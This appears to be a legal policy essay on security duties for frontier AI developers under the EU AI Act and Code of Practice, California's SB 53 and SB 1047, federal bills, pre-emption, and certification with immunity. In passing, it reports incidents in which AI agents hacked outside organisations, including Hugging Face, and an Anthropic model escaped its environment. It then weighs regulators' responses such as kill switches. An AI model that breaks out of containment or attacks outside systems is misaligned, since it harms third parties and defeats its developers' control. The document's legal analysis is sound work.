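The Code also requires regular security reviews by independent outsiders. Before putting a model on the market, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining how its measures meet the Security Goal and how closely they match outside guidance. The Code gives RAND's report on model weights as an example of such guidance.

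Under SB 53, a developer could write a plan that ignored insiders altogether. The Code requires signatories to address insiders, although a signatory could still claim to protect against ordinary employees and not sophisticated ones, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. The Code also lets each company choose how strong an outside attacker it will withstand. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version dropped it. Each company therefore partly sets its own security level under the Code, though a regulator can find that level too low.

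Other wording raises the required level of security. In the official text from the European Commission (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless something less advanced would conclusively rule out the risk. American negligence law requires less. However, the security commitment doesn't apply to models less capable than one anybody can already download. That exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it means the commitment can stop applying to a given model as downloadable models improve.

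The Code also treats theft of model weights differently from the American statutes. Signatories have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including such theft, even if no one has been hurt.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta declined. Non-signatories must still comply with Article 55 and can show it in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Adherence to the Code isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance either, according to a warning quoted in the institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, suggested that the Code might influence expectations worldwide as a minimum standard of practice. In an American negligence suit, an expert witness could cite it as a standard that most of the defendant's competitors had publicly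 accepted.

### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

The Commission has begun using its new powers. In late August it confirmed sending formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. One subject of the investigation was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

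On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. The European Commission responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had also asked whether the breaches had reached organisations based in the EU. Unlike the 15 states that wrote to OpenAI in August, the Commission can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers.

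The companies' best defence is an exemption for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing or development on models "prior to their being placed on the market", as quoted in an analysis by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the German think tank cep, concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Many of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, which seems to fit the exemption exactly.

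The most practical answer is that KQED names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved and describes only the other as a pre-release model. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, the exemption wouldn't cover its use of that model. The same question applies to Anthropic, since it is unclear whether its escaped Claude model was on sale.

Another answer relies on Article 55, which requires providers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale. That duty would mean little if it began only at launch. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Code supports this reading, because signatories agree to protect models "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. However, the Code is voluntary and explains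 the law, so it can't widen the law's scope.

The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial meant to gather data about a system's intended use. The agents' attacks on real servers don't fit that definition, because OpenAI didn't intend to test anything on Hugging Face.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act excludes models they keep in-house. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face incident but that the Act may not cover future incidents. The Commission seems to have a reasonable case against a company that tests a model already on the market, and a much harder one if every model involved existed only for research. California's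 SB 53, though a weaker statute, reaches further in the research-only case, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model, and the company's framework must cover internal use.

### SB 1047 and the export rule

California nearly enacted a law much more like the European one. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or enabling mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before training started, a developer would have needed reasonable protections against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and the ability to shut the model down completely. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report the theft of weights within 72 hours if the theft increased the risk of such harm.

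The attorney general could have asked for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. On a $1 billion training run, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

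Supporters of SB 1047 could say that it added little burden, since negligence law already requires reasonable care. The bill would mainly have made it certain that developers owe that care to strangers and let a public official enforce it before anyone was hurt, the two things a victim of weight theft most lacks. Critics called the bill heavy-handed, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, and worried about developers of open models, who can't control what others do with published weights. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". That is a fair criticism of measuring danger by size, but SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

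In January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries. It exempted published weights and companies from a group of close allies. It also set security standards for companies that wanted general permission to run large numbers of advanced chips abroad. The department withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it, saying it would stifle American innovation and damage relations with countries it placed in lower tiers.

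An export licence is a poor substitute for a duty of security because it governs where a developer deliberately sends its weights, not whether they are protected from theft. But the rule would have made the government decide, for the first time, which places were safe enough to store a frontier model, and no federal regulation now requires it to.

### Publishing a plan without helping thieves

When a law relies on published security plans, the details that let outsiders judge a plan can also help thieves. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

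Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, criticised the trade secret exemption while these bills were still drafts. Almost anything inside an AI company can qualify as a trade secret, including methods for testing safety, and companies have a reason to claim secrecy even when a court might reject the claim. The drafts gave the state no procedure for contesting a redaction. Hattingh proposed that the attorney general should be able to challenge redactions, and that trade secrecy shouldn't justify hiding what the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act includes those changes, although the attorney general could presumably subpoena the full text in an investigation.

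Delay could make the problem harder to fix. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and trade secrets count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data that a pesticide maker had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but not for data submitted when the law made no such promise. Hattingh therefore worries that if statutes always defer to trade secrecy, developers will come to expect it, and later legislatures will have to compensate them for requiring disclosure. Legislatures could avoid this by offering developers something in return for disclosure. Hattingh cites a federal liability bill under which developers that want protection from suits must publish information about their products, and may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated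 to safety.

These reforms would change less for the security of weights than they seem to. A developer that couldn't cite trade secrecy could still redact descriptions of its defences on cybersecurity grounds, and it would often be right to, because publishing the layout of the network that holds the weights would help an attacker much more than it would help a voter.

Much of what outsiders need to know isn't sensitive. A company can disclose which class of attacker it aims to withstand, whether that includes its own staff, how many people can access the weights, and whether an independent reviewer found that the controls worked. Foreign intelligence services would learn little from a statement that a developer had reached SL3, except perhaps that it was an easier target than a rival at SL4, and a capable agency could probably find that out anyway.

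Under the European system, the AI Office receives the full report, and the company publishes a summary if necessary. This lets a regulator judge the details without making them public. But the AI Office accumulates descriptions of how several frontier developers protect their models, which makes it a target. Outsiders must also trust a small unit to read the reports properly.

### Federal bills and pre-emption

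Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI security by early December 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release advanced systems that had not complied with it. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department already guards nuclear secrets and could examine a developer's defences without publishing them. Opponents would say that the programme could delay useful products and that a ban on release does nothing about a model that escapes before release.

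After the Hugging Face break-in, US lawmakers also proposed that developers build a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, according to Tech Policy Press. This would cost little compared with the harm it might prevent, but it only helps if someone knows there is an emergency, and OpenAI took days to connect its agents to the attack. A kill switch also wouldn't work on a stolen copy running on the thief's machines. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

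The larger dispute is about whether federal law should displace, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so agencies would have to persuade a court that a statute such as SB 53 violates the Constitution or existing federal law. Objecting only to the statute's effects in other states would be a weak argument. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of those pigs were raised in other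 states.

The case for a single national rule is stronger for security than for most AI issues. A developer protects the same weights in every state, and defending them against foreign intelligence services requires help that only the federal government can give. States also compete for AI companies and may be tempted to regulate them lightly. The case against is that Congress could remove state rules without replacing them. Conflicting state standards are also less of a concern now that New York has copied California's rules. Both states let developers satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if a state regulator approves it, which achieves some uniformity without pre-emption.

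The wording of a federal pre-emption clause could matter more than whether Congress passes one, because negligence law and California's Unfair Competition Law are state law too. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute displacing any state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not bar ordinary injury suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a statute displacing state "requirements" for medical devices did bar such suits, because a jury's verdict also imposes a requirement. A clause of the second kind could bar most of the claims that a third party injured by a stolen model might have, even if the senators who voted for it meant only to displace SB 53.

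### Immunity for certified firms

Some proposals, such as Ball's plan for licensed private certifiers, would protect developers from lawsuits if they accept outside inspection. California's SB 813 proposed a similar arrangement in 2025, with the attorney general choosing the certifiers, but it stalled in the legislature that year. These proposals offer more protection than Ohio's defence for data-breach suits, which a company still has to prove in court.

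Certification is attractive for security because an inspector can look at access logs, try to steal a dummy set of weights and tell the company to fix any weaknesses, without publishing anything. A jury sees the same evidence years later, if at all. Certifiers could update their standards every few months as attackers improve, and developers would know in advance what they had to do. Ball thinks competition between certifiers would also produce better standards than a single agency would.

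Competition among certifiers could just as easily weaken standards. Developers would choose and pay their certifiers, so a strict certifier might lose customers to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. Ball's answer is that the government could revoke a careless certifier's licence, but it would need enough expertise to notice the carelessness before a theft exposed it. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a certifier that lost one client might lose much of its income, so the pressure to be lenient would be unusually strong.

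Immunity also shifts the remaining risk from developers to victims. Suppose a certified developer met every standard, but an intruder stole its model anyway and used it to attack a hospital, where a patient died. With full immunity, the patient's family could sue only the thief. If the certificate counted only as evidence of reasonable care, the developer would have a strong defence, but the family could still win by showing that the developer had let its security slip after the inspection. Security depends so much on daily conduct that a certificate is weak proof of what staff were doing months later. A legislature that wanted to give developers firmer protection could grant immunity only from punitive damages, as Connecticut does for data breaches, or pair immunity with a compensation fund that certified developers pay into.
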